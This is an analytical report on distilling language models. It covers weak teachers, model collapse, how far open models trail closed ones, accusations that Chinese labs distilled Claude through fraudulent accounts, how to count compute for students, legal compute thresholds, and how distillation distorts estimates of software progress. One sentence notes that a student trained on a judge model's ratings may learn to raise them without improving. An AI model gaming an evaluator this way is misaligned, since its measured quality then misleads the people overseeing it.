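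Checking only the final answer lets through solutions that reach it by bad reasoning. In a human review of the MATH solutions, Bansal and colleagues found that this happened 7 percentage points more often with the smaller Gemma model. Yet the students trained on its solutions reasoned badly no more often than the other students. The researchers also tried working without the known answers, either keeping every solution or having a language model judge them. The smaller teacher then no longer had a reliable advantage and lost in some settings.

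Many valuable skills have no answer key. No test can show whether an essay is insightful or a research plan is wise, and a language model that judges them makes errors and has its own preferences. A student trained on that model's ratings may learn to raise them without improving. Weaker teachers can still be useful for such skills. In the same study, a student followed instructions 12.8% better after training on Gemini Flash's answers than on Pro's, for the same money and with no answer key. But a program can easily check whether a student obeyed an instruction such as a word limit, so this result is little evidence about skills that take judgement to assess.

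Repeatedly training models on unfiltered model text makes them worse, an effect called model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one passage in 1,000 mentions a fact, and a developer trains a new model on 1,000 passages written by the old one. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the new model then writes all the training text for the next one, later models can't learn the fact. The text also grows more uniform, and errors accumulate. Keeping some human text in every round prevents much of this, which fits the earlier finding that synthetic text works best when mixed with web pages.

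### Can a company catch up with a tenth of the compute?

Companies that train on a competitor's model hope to gain on it and perhaps overtake it. In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether a developer could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined.

A saving in compute narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one. Epoch AI doubts that new methods have this effect, because companies need compute to test them and some methods, such as the transformer, save more in larger training runs. Leaders can also copy their rivals' methods, since they read their competitors' papers too. Copying takes time as well. A company that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months for a training run,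 during which the leader makes further progress.

Developers who can use a stronger model can train on its outputs to catch up, but the company with the strongest model has no better one to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively estimates the resulting saving at several-fold for broad abilities and more for narrow ones. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation could account for at most a sixfold saving.

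A fourfold saving, for example, would cut a tenfold disadvantage to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows the gap severalfold without closing it. The poorer company still needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, and the leaders can withhold their best models from it. The evidence is patchy, and an occasional breakthrough can narrow the gap further. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI's speculative guess for OpenAI's rival model, o1, is ten times that.

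### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a rough idea of how well followers keep up. Most of the best ones come from Chinese companies. Their lag is usually measured as the time between the releases of a closed model and an open one that matches it. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months.

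The lag is longer on some skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, open models trailed by about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and by six to seven months in October in cybersecurity.

Public benchmarks may also understate how far weaker models trail stronger ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model for a public test, and text from a stronger model is a convenient source of training material.

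In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report a faster trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. By their measure, that time has halved with each era. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview, the first reasoning model, after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

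The trend covers only three eras, and the choice of tests affects it. On Cloutier and colleagues' combined tests, Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, yet they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. Release dates also understate the lead. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, so its lead was larger than customers could see.

None of these figures measures the effect of distillation alone. Followers also use published research, and a leader shows them that something is possible before they have to spend money on it. The figures aren't for small models either, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

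### The dispute over training on rivals' outputs

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to that model within a day.

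Anthropic accepts that distillation is a normal method, which leading developers use on their own models. It objects that rivals can use distillation to take capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. It adds that the copies are unlikely to keep safeguards against misuse, such as help with biological weapons. It also argues that these rivals' rapid progress depends in significant part on American models, so people are wrong to take it as proof that limits on chip exports have failed.

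The US government took up the charge in April, when a White House memorandum accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). The memorandum also conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

In July the memorandum's author, the presidential adviser Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of their strategy (Caixin Global, 2026, *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*). OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot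 at the end of that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard and of trying to suppress competition. American companies do build on Chinese work. O'Brien notes that the maker of Cursor, a popular American coding tool, based a recent product on a Moonshot model. But Moonshot had released that model openly, while Anthropic's terms forbid what it accuses Moonshot of doing.

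The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company gained. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's exchanges would come to only 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what it used to train R1's students. But a thousand well-chosen examples greatly improved the s1 model, so even a small collection could matter. Anthropic's later counts are much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports more than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba between May and July, but notes that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI.

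In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, the security researcher Lebovic (2026) disputes the memorandum's claim that copies fall short of the originals. Z.ai's GLM 5.1, which critics say learned from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus on a private test of ten hacking scenarios. The models had to find and exploit real flaws that were not public, so GLM 5.1 could not have memorised the answers. A Qwen model that can run on a laptop when compressed also beat Opus in some scenarios.

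If the accusation is true, the student has passed its teacher, though only in one field. On the index in Epoch AI's comparison, GLM 5.1 scores 149.9 and Opus 4.6 scores 155.3, with overlapping margins of error. The test also had only ten scenarios, and if Opus held back from attacking systems because of its safety training, that would be scored as inability. Two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had already overtaken GLM 5.1 on the test by the time Lebovic published the results.

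The accusation is harder to support for Kimi K3. In July 2026, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the newsletter Interconnects that distillation contributed little, if anything, to the model. K3 ranked third on one widely used index of model capability, behind only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Lambert thinks a company could not get so close by copying. Moonshot also reports that changes to the model's design, training and data made it about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as Kimi K2. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that other researchers also objected to the charge, citing the lack of public evidence for it.

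The timing gives Lambert some support. Cloutier and colleagues' estimated release date for Fable 5 is only about five weeks before K3's release. Fable 5's outputs could have improved the last stages of K3's training, but they can hardly explain the pretraining of such a large model. Earlier Claude models could have contributed for longer. A high rank also doesn't rule out distillation, since a good student can come close to its teacher.

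Both sides can be partly right. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies, but several other factors matter at least as much, including genuine innovation by Chinese researchers.

Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a better test. The company said in October that they had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If these companies rely mainly on distillation, their next models should fall further behind, unless they can distill another company's models instead. If the lag stays near four months, their own research probably matters more than the accusers believe.

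## Whose compute should be counted when a student is trained?

A company that distils another company's model benefits from a training run it did not pay for. Whether to count that run in the student's training compute is partly a matter of choice, and for one of DeepSeek's R1 students the choice changes the total by a factor of more than 20,000.

The student-only count includes only the operations that trained the student. Most published figures are student-only counts, including the 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for phi-1. The generation count adds the operations the teacher used to write the student's training text, or to compute probabilities for it. The full count also adds the teacher's training. The shared count adds only part of that training, because the teacher usually has other uses. If ten students learn from one teacher, each student's count might include a tenth of the teacher's training.

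The generation count approximates the extra compute needed for one more student when the teacher already exists. The shared count is the average compute per student. The full count is all the compute needed by a developer who starts without a teacher.

### The cost equation

In their study of distillation scaling laws, Busbridge and colleagues put all these counts into one equation:

C ≈ 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T) × (δ_L × D_S + δ_P × 3D_T)

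F(N) is the number of operations that a model with N parameters needs to process one token, usually about 2N. The subscript S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The equation has three parts:

- 3F(N_S)D_S is the student's training on D_S tokens. The 3 is there because training works backwards through the network as well as forwards.
- F(N_T)D_S is the teacher's work in computing probabilities for the same tokens.
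- 3F(N_T)D_T is the teacher's own training on D_T tokens.

The two δs are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the teacher's compute is counted toward the student's total. Setting both to 0 gives the student-only count, and setting both to 1 gives the full count. Setting δ_L to 1 and δ_P to 0 gives the generation count, and changing δ_P to a fraction gives a shared count. Busbridge and colleagues used only 0 and 1 in their scenarios. One scenario, with δ_L at 0 and δ_P at 1, covers a developer who trains a teacher, stores its outputs and reuses them for many students.

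If F(N) is 2N, training the student takes 6N_S operations per token and running the teacher takes 2N_T. A teacher three times the student's size uses as much compute as the student's training, and one ten times its size uses over three times as much. Counting only the student's training can therefore leave out most of the compute, even if the teacher's own training is counted as zero.

(The 2N rule is itself too low for small models that process long texts, because it leaves out the work of attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. Busbridge and colleagues use a corrected formula for F, and reasoning traces are long enough for the correction to matter.)

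The equation applies to a teacher that grades existing text. If the teacher writes the text instead, as R1 did, D_S in the teacher's part becomes the number of tokens it writes, including any the developer throws away. If the student makes several passes over the text, only the student's part grows.

### When distillation pays

If only the student's compute is counted, a developer can choose whichever teacher suits the student best, regardless of how much compute the teacher uses. Distillation is then worthwhile until the student's compute reaches the scaling law's threshold, which is higher for larger students.

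Counting the compute used to generate training data makes the choice of teacher a trade-off. A stronger teacher usually gives a better signal, but if it is also larger, it uses more compute per token and leaves less for the student.

When the teacher's compute is counted along with the student's, distilling a single student never beats training it directly, whatever the compute budget. Busbridge and colleagues say this is to be expected, since otherwise training a model directly for the desired objective would work less well than training it through a second model.

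"Distillation Scaling Laws" calculates how a developer who must supply all the compute should divide it between training the teacher, running the teacher and training the student. For a student of up to about 3 billion parameters and a budget of up to 10²¹ FLOP, most of the compute should go to training the teacher. At 10²⁵ FLOP or more, training the student and running the teacher should get equal shares, and training the teacher much less. For a student above 10 billion parameters, a small budget should go mostly to training the student, and a large one should be split about equally among all three. Counting only the student's training would therefore leave out between half and two thirds of the compute in the large runs.

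The best teacher in these calculations is only slightly larger than its student. A larger teacher takes too much compute to run over so many tokens, so the developer does better to train a smaller one for longer. R1 is far larger than its students, which makes sense because DeepSeek did not build it to train them.

These findings concern loss on web text, so they do not prove that distilling reasoning traces would be inefficient if the teacher's compute were counted. Nobody has tried spending all of R1's compute on a model the size of one of its students.

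### The bill for one R1 student

R1 grew out of DeepSeek's V3 base model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its pretraining compute was therefore

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek's reported processor time supports this figure. Pretraining took 2.66 million processor-hours, which implies 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each processor. That is about a third of the chip's peak at 16-bit precision, an ordinary rate for a large run. Epoch AI's figure for R1 is higher, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, presumably because it includes the later reinforcement learning. Using it would make the savings below about a fifth larger.

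The 7B student started from a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens:

6 × 7.6 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

DeepSeek used the mathematical version of this model, which had trained on roughly a trillion more tokens. That adds about 6%, which I leave out of the totals.

For the transfer, R1 wrote about 4 billion tokens, at 2 operations per parameter for each token, and the student then trained on them:

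generation: 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP

one pass of training: 6 × 7.6 billion × 4 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The transfer took about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, or 0.06% of the compute used to train the student's base model. This estimate is rough, but even if R1 wrote four answers for every one that DeepSeek kept, and the student made three passes over the data, the share would rise only to 0.2%.

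The next table gives the student's total compute under each count and, in brackets, how many times larger R1's pretraining compute was. The shared count divides R1's training compute equally among its six students.

| Count | Transfer only | With the student's base model |
|---|---|---|
| Student-only | 1.8 × 10²⁰ (18,000) | 8.2 × 10²³ (4.0) |
| Generation | 4.8 × 10²⁰ (6,900) | 8.2 × 10²³ (4.0) |
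| Shared, one sixth | 5.5 × 10²³ (6.0) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ (2.4) |
| Full | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (1.0) | 4.1 × 10²⁴ (0.8) |

The apparent saving in compute ranges from 18,000-fold to none, depending on whose compute is counted. In the full count, which includes the base model's compute, the student took 25% more compute than R1's pretraining.

The 4-fold saving is the ratio between the compute used in two pretraining runs, and it would be the same if DeepSeek had never trained the student. Distillation itself turned an existing model into a much better reasoner for almost no extra compute, which only the left-hand column shows.

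None of these ratios measures a true gain in compute efficiency, because the student is less capable than R1. Measuring a true gain would require comparing the student with a model of the same size that reached the same scores without a teacher, and nobody knows how much compute it would take to train that model.

The shared count also depends heavily on the assumed number of uses. With the base model included, two uses give a saving of 1.3-fold, six give 2.4-fold and a hundred give 3.8-fold. R1 also answered questions for the public, so dividing its compute among students alone assigns them too much. Dividing by tokens would be fairer, but nobody knows how many tokens a model will generate until it goes out of use, and nobody will ever know R1's total because anyone can download it.

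The full count has a different weakness, which is that a teacher may itself have learned from other models. Qwen's developers used larger Qwen models to write some of the training text for Qwen2.5, so a strict count would include those models and any that they had learned from. The full count also counts the same run repeatedly. Including R1's pretraining in full for each of its six students would record 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a single run that took 3.3 × 10²⁴.

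### Why effective compute fails for students

Effective compute needs a definite figure for both the training compute and the compute efficiency gain. A student has neither.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that people who record a small model's training compute usually leave out the compute of the larger model that helped produce it. When they use those records to measure software progress, they mistake the missing compute for a large efficiency gain. Ho's own example, the 3% figure for DistilBERT, contains this error.

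The gain is real for a developer who already has a teacher, but it doesn't measure how much less compute it takes to build the student from nothing. It is better called a catch-up gain, meaning a saving available only to those who can use a stronger existing model.

Ho also argues that distillation does not let a given amount of compute reach capabilities that nobody has reached. Suppose the best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a student matches it with 2 × 10²⁴, a 5-fold gain. By the usual definition, a developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOP on the student's recipe has 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute and should get a model well beyond the frontier. But the recipe needs a teacher, and none exists at that level, so the larger student would end up near the old frontier and the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP would be close to 1.

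Distillation shifts the curve of capability against compute only below the teacher's level. A stronger teacher changes the size of that shift even when the student's recipe stays the same. The gain therefore depends on both the recipe and the teacher, so one number for the recipe cannot describe it.

Students can outperform their teachers with the help of a checker or reinforcement learning. These methods do not require a stronger model, so they can also improve frontier models. They do require a great many attempts, and the compute for those attempts should be counted in the total. Counting only the student's compute would leave out attempts that another model wrote and make the method look more efficient than it is.

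Frontier models may have this problem too. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it appeared, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

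The EU uses something like the generation count. A recital to the AI Act says that training compute covers activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also include compute for generating synthetic data. The recital does not list training the model that generates the data.

SB 53 is closer to counting only the student's training compute, including that of its base model. It counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data.

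Counting the compute a teacher uses to generate training text matters for students pretrained mostly on synthetic text, but makes almost no difference for those fine-tuned on reasoning traces. R1's student is far below both lines on every count, because R1 itself is below them. A larger, invented teacher is a better test. It uses 200 billion parameters per token, took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and generates 100 billion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The student's training takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the generation only 4 × 10²², so the student stays below the EU's line with or without generation. The teacher would have to generate about 16 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens to push the student over it.

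The full count would put the same student above the 10²⁶ threshold, but developers often could not calculate that count. A company that buys answers from a closed model knows how many tokens it received, but not how many parameters produced them or how much compute was used to train the model. Without the number of parameters, it could not calculate even the generation count exactly.

As a rule of thumb under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek's transfer added 0.06%, so a company could transform a model's reasoning and still not count as having made a new model.

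The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took another approach. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This avoided having to divide up the teacher's training compute, because coverage depended only on the student's origin and the cost of its compute. But $5 million is a high threshold for a small model. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and $2 per processor-hour, the compute for R1's 7B student would cost about $1.1 million, nearly all of it for the base model.

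*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use a threshold only to pick out models for further scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, and that they should update it and combine it with other measures. A threshold used this way can flag harmless models without doing much damage, because closer examination will clear them. Missing capable models, including those produced by distillation, is a more serious problem because nobody examines models that fall below the threshold.

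Meanwhile, the number of models above any fixed compute threshold is growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would leave even more student models below it.

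### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. They included some that advanced the frontier, which gives regulators a reason to lower the compute threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected it to speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

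A law that relies only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore miss some of the world's most capable models. McCandlish said this had already happened, and that the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had supported SB 53 but called the bill's threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large developers. Anthropic says the change may affect it more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

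*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October that a draft bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups. The objection has some force, because 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million at the rates used above, which a well-funded startup can afford. But a law could exempt most startups at either threshold by defining large developers partly by revenue. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

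It is unclear how much of Anthropic's low figure comes from distillation. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion of the disclosure. Neither account specifies whether it also includes the compute used to generate text with other Claude models. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded 10²⁶. Nesov also speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5's base model. If so, Opus could be below 10²⁶ when only its own training is counted and above it when the teacher's compute is included.

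What the disclosure means depends on whether Anthropic needed a larger model first. If it reached the frontier below 10²⁶ FLOP through better methods alone, another company with the same methods could do it too. Otherwise, somebody still has to train that larger model.

backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms because it assumes inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If a dangerous model needs less compute, inspectors have more clusters to monitor. Nesov replies that the strongest models may still need a lot of compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. Both the original FLOP figure and the efficiency gain are guesses,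 and the calculation assumes a developer has no teacher model. A developer who could train on Fable's outputs might need much less compute.

### Which count suits which purpose?

For regulation, the generation count with the base model included is the best of the four. It covers work the developer did or ordered, and an auditor can check it when the developer uses its own teacher. The shared count would not work, because a model's legal status could change whenever someone used its teacher for something else. The full count is often impossible to calculate. But the generation count will miss most students, so a rule meant to cover them has to be based on something besides compute. Regulators could test what a model can do, or require developers to report which models wrote their training text and how much of it.

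Measuring the model itself avoids the question of whose compute to count, but the choice of measure matters. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they had reached a certain ability to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main drawback is serious for students because DeepSeek fine-tuned its students after they were pretrained, so a limit on pretraining loss would treat the 7B student exactly like the Qwen model it started from.

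A forecaster who wants to know when some model will first reach a new capability should add up the compute of all the training runs that led to a result, counting each run once. At the frontier there is no stronger teacher to learn from, so a company has to pay for whatever large run the capability requires. If it keeps the large model private and releases only a student, the student's compute is a misleading guide to how much the next advance will take. Leaving known students out of the data is simpler, but it fails when companies keep their use of distillation secret.

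A forecast of how soon a capability will spread should use the generation count, usually without the base model's training compute. Someone who can download a good base model does not have to train it again, just as someone with access to R1 did not have to repeat DeepSeek's work. On this basis, the count for R1's 7B student is 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or only 1.8 × 10²⁰ for a developer who already has R1's answers. Eight processors running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could do the smaller amount in about 16 hours.

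At that price, compute no longer limits the spread of such a skill. The spread depends instead on when a strong enough teacher becomes available, whether its owner can keep others from collecting its answers, and whether a suitable base model is free to download. The forecast also has to be for a particular skill, because the 7B student came much closer to R1 on MATH-500 than on GPQA.

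## What does this do to estimates and forecasts of effective compute?

Forecasters often project how capable AI will be in a few years by multiplying the growth in training compute by software progress, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Errors in either rate compound over the years. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" forecast of human-level AI originally had a median of around 2050. Epoch AI reports that the writer Scott Alexander thinks this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. Models distilled from stronger ones can cause the opposite error, by making software progress look faster than it is for a company that has no stronger model to learn from.

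### Two ways to measure software progress

The simpler method is to pick a score and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. If one model reached the score with 10²⁵ FLOP and another reached it two years later with 10²³, the requirement fell 100-fold, or 10-fold per year. Few models have exactly the same score, so researchers group models with scores in a narrow range and fit a line through the ones that used the least compute.

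A trend line fitted to so few models can be wildly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or 244 million-fold, in a year. Another such fit gave 30,000-fold. Ho, who reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026, treats such results as outliers and looks at the median across many score levels.

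The other method fits one equation to all the models at once. A simple version is

capability = a × log₁₀(compute) + b × years + constant

where a is the number of points a model gains from ten times the compute, and b is the number it gains from a year of better software at the same compute. The compute needed for a fixed capability then falls by a factor of 10^(b/a) each year. If a were 10 points and b were 8, software progress would be 10^0.8, or 6.3-fold per year.

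This uses more of the data, but the accuracy of the answer depends on the equation. The equation above assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias one of Ho's estimates in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Both methods also need each model's training compute, which companies rarely publish. If outsiders guess too high, as they did for many of Anthropic's 2026 models, they will underestimate software progress.

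Ho's review covers two studies he wrote with colleagues, in 2024 and 2025, and two 2025 studies by others, one by Aaron Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table gives the studies' estimates of the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year.

| Estimate | Method | Per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Both | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
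| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Equation | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Both | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Fixed score | 16× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's own guess, 2026 | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Scher and Ho give 80% ranges, and the others are 95% ranges. Scher's range goes with an overall guess of 20×, slightly above the 16× median of the fitted lines. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues also gave 10× and 20× using other methods on similar data. Ho's guess of 10× includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which none of the four studies fully captures.

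### Where students enter the data

The fixed-score method is more exposed to distillation, because a student can easily be the model that uses the least compute to reach a given score. Suppose a model reaches some score with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, one developer reaches it with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without a teacher, and another reaches it with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by training a student on a stronger model's outputs. The method would show about 9-fold progress, but only about 3-fold if nobody had trained the stronger model.

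The equation method uses data from many models, including students. Students score too high for their recorded compute, which usually leaves out the teacher's, and they have become more common over time. Part of their advantage therefore appears in the fit as an effect of time, which raises b.

This matters more for some studies than others. The 2024 study covers only pretraining and measures capability by loss, so students fine-tuned on reasoning traces could hardly affect its result, though models pretrained on synthetic text could. The 2025 studies include some gains from later training, so fine-tuned students could affect their results. That might help explain why two of the three found faster progress, but the third, by Whitfill and colleagues, found the same 3× as the 2024 study.

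Ho says that some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, but he doesn't say which studies. Excluding all distilled models and synthetic data is probably impossible, because developers often don't disclose whether models wrote any of their training text. The same problem can affect a simple comparison of two models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on MMLU, and Ho uses this comparison to estimate software progress of 2× to 5× per year. But OpenAI already had far stronger models that could have helped produce gpt-oss-20b's training data, so some of that progress may be a catch-up gain.

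### How much would the correction change?

Suppose training compute grows 4-fold per year and software progress is 10-fold per year. If catch-up gains account for a factor of 3 in the software progress, a company at the frontier gets only the remaining 10/3, or about 3.3-fold.

| | All software progress | Without catch-up gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, per year | 4× | 4× |
| Software progress, per year | 10× | 3.3× |
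| Effective compute, per year | 40× | 13× |
| Effective compute after three years | 64,000× | 2,400× |
| The same in orders of magnitude | 4.8 | 3.4 |

The frontier would take about four years and three months, instead of three years, to gain 4.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

This example makes the strong assumption that the factor of 3 recurs every year, so that distillation reduces the compute needed 3-fold in the first year, 9-fold by the second and 27-fold by the third. Epoch AI tentatively estimated a several-fold reduction in total for broad abilities, most of which would appear as a single jump when distillation became common. If the factor of 3 applies only once, the frontier gains 4.3 orders of magnitude over the three years, and the correction is only half an order of magnitude. A recurring factor is easier to believe for narrow skills such as competition mathematics, where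 distillation has reduced compute much more.

Either correction is small compared with the uncertainty about software progress. If compute keeps growing 4-fold a year, effective compute grows by 2.7 orders of magnitude in three years at the low end of Ho's range and by 6.9 at the high end. So distillation is a good reason to lower a forecast somewhat, but a forecaster who gets the distillation share exactly right could still be wrong by a factor of thousands.

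### Better data or better algorithms?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If the compute needed to match a given capability fell 10-fold per year, it would have fallen about a million-fold between them. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are. Something besides new algorithms must have contributed, and whether the progress continues depends partly on what it was.

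Beren Millidge argues that much of the growth in effective compute came from better data. Qwen3 has almost the same design and training method as Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen's larger and better-targeted training text. Companies also pay heavily for such text. Millidge says Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell examples and ratings written by people, each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers.

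Millidge suggested training old and new model recipes on old and new data as a test. The 2026 experiment that combined seven recipes with seven text collections did almost exactly this, and found that data mattered much more than the recipe.

Better data partly changes what models are good at. Qwen3's developers gave it huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are what benchmarks test. Llama 2 probably still knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't measure that. If most of the progress came from this change, a rate of software progress measured on benchmarks will overstate progress on tasks for which nobody has written training data. Ho makes a milder version of the same point and would lower the estimates only a little, because models generalise to some extent.

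People who discussed Millidge's argument online had two main objections. One is that progress through data is still progress. AI companies can keep finding valuable skills that their models lack and adding training data for them to the next training run, and this alone might automate much of the economy. People who make this objection accept Millidge's account of the past and dispute only the conclusion that progress will be slower.

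The other objection is that algorithms already seem to explain nearly all of the gain. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the older LSTM in their paper on the origin of algorithmic progress. They traced a 6,930-fold gain over 11 years to particular changes in method. An extrapolation from Ho's 2024 study puts the total at 22,000-fold, which would leave only a factor of about 3 for data. But a coauthor of Gundlach's paper replied in the discussion that this misreads it. The paper measures loss, doesn't claim that data fills the gap, and can't capture important methods such as instruction tuning. Loss on a fixed body of text would miss most of what targeted training data does, so the 6,930-fold figure is weak evidence against Millidge.

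The value of better data may also fade in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper that found that filtering helped at small amounts of compute, but that at large amounts it was best not to filter at all. If so, the 12-fold gain from data in the 2026 experiment, which used only small runs, is too high an estimate for frontier models. The value of data written to teach a particular skill might not fade in the same way, since even an unlimited amount of ordinary web text contains few worked examples of some skills.

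### Methods whose gains grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues' own explanation is that a few methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. For example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the run. Similarly, switching to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data makes almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but cuts compute by a factor of ten or more in frontier runs.

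A company that adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only built larger models would get a bigger gain from it every year. The company's measured software progress would look like the result of a steady stream of discoveries.

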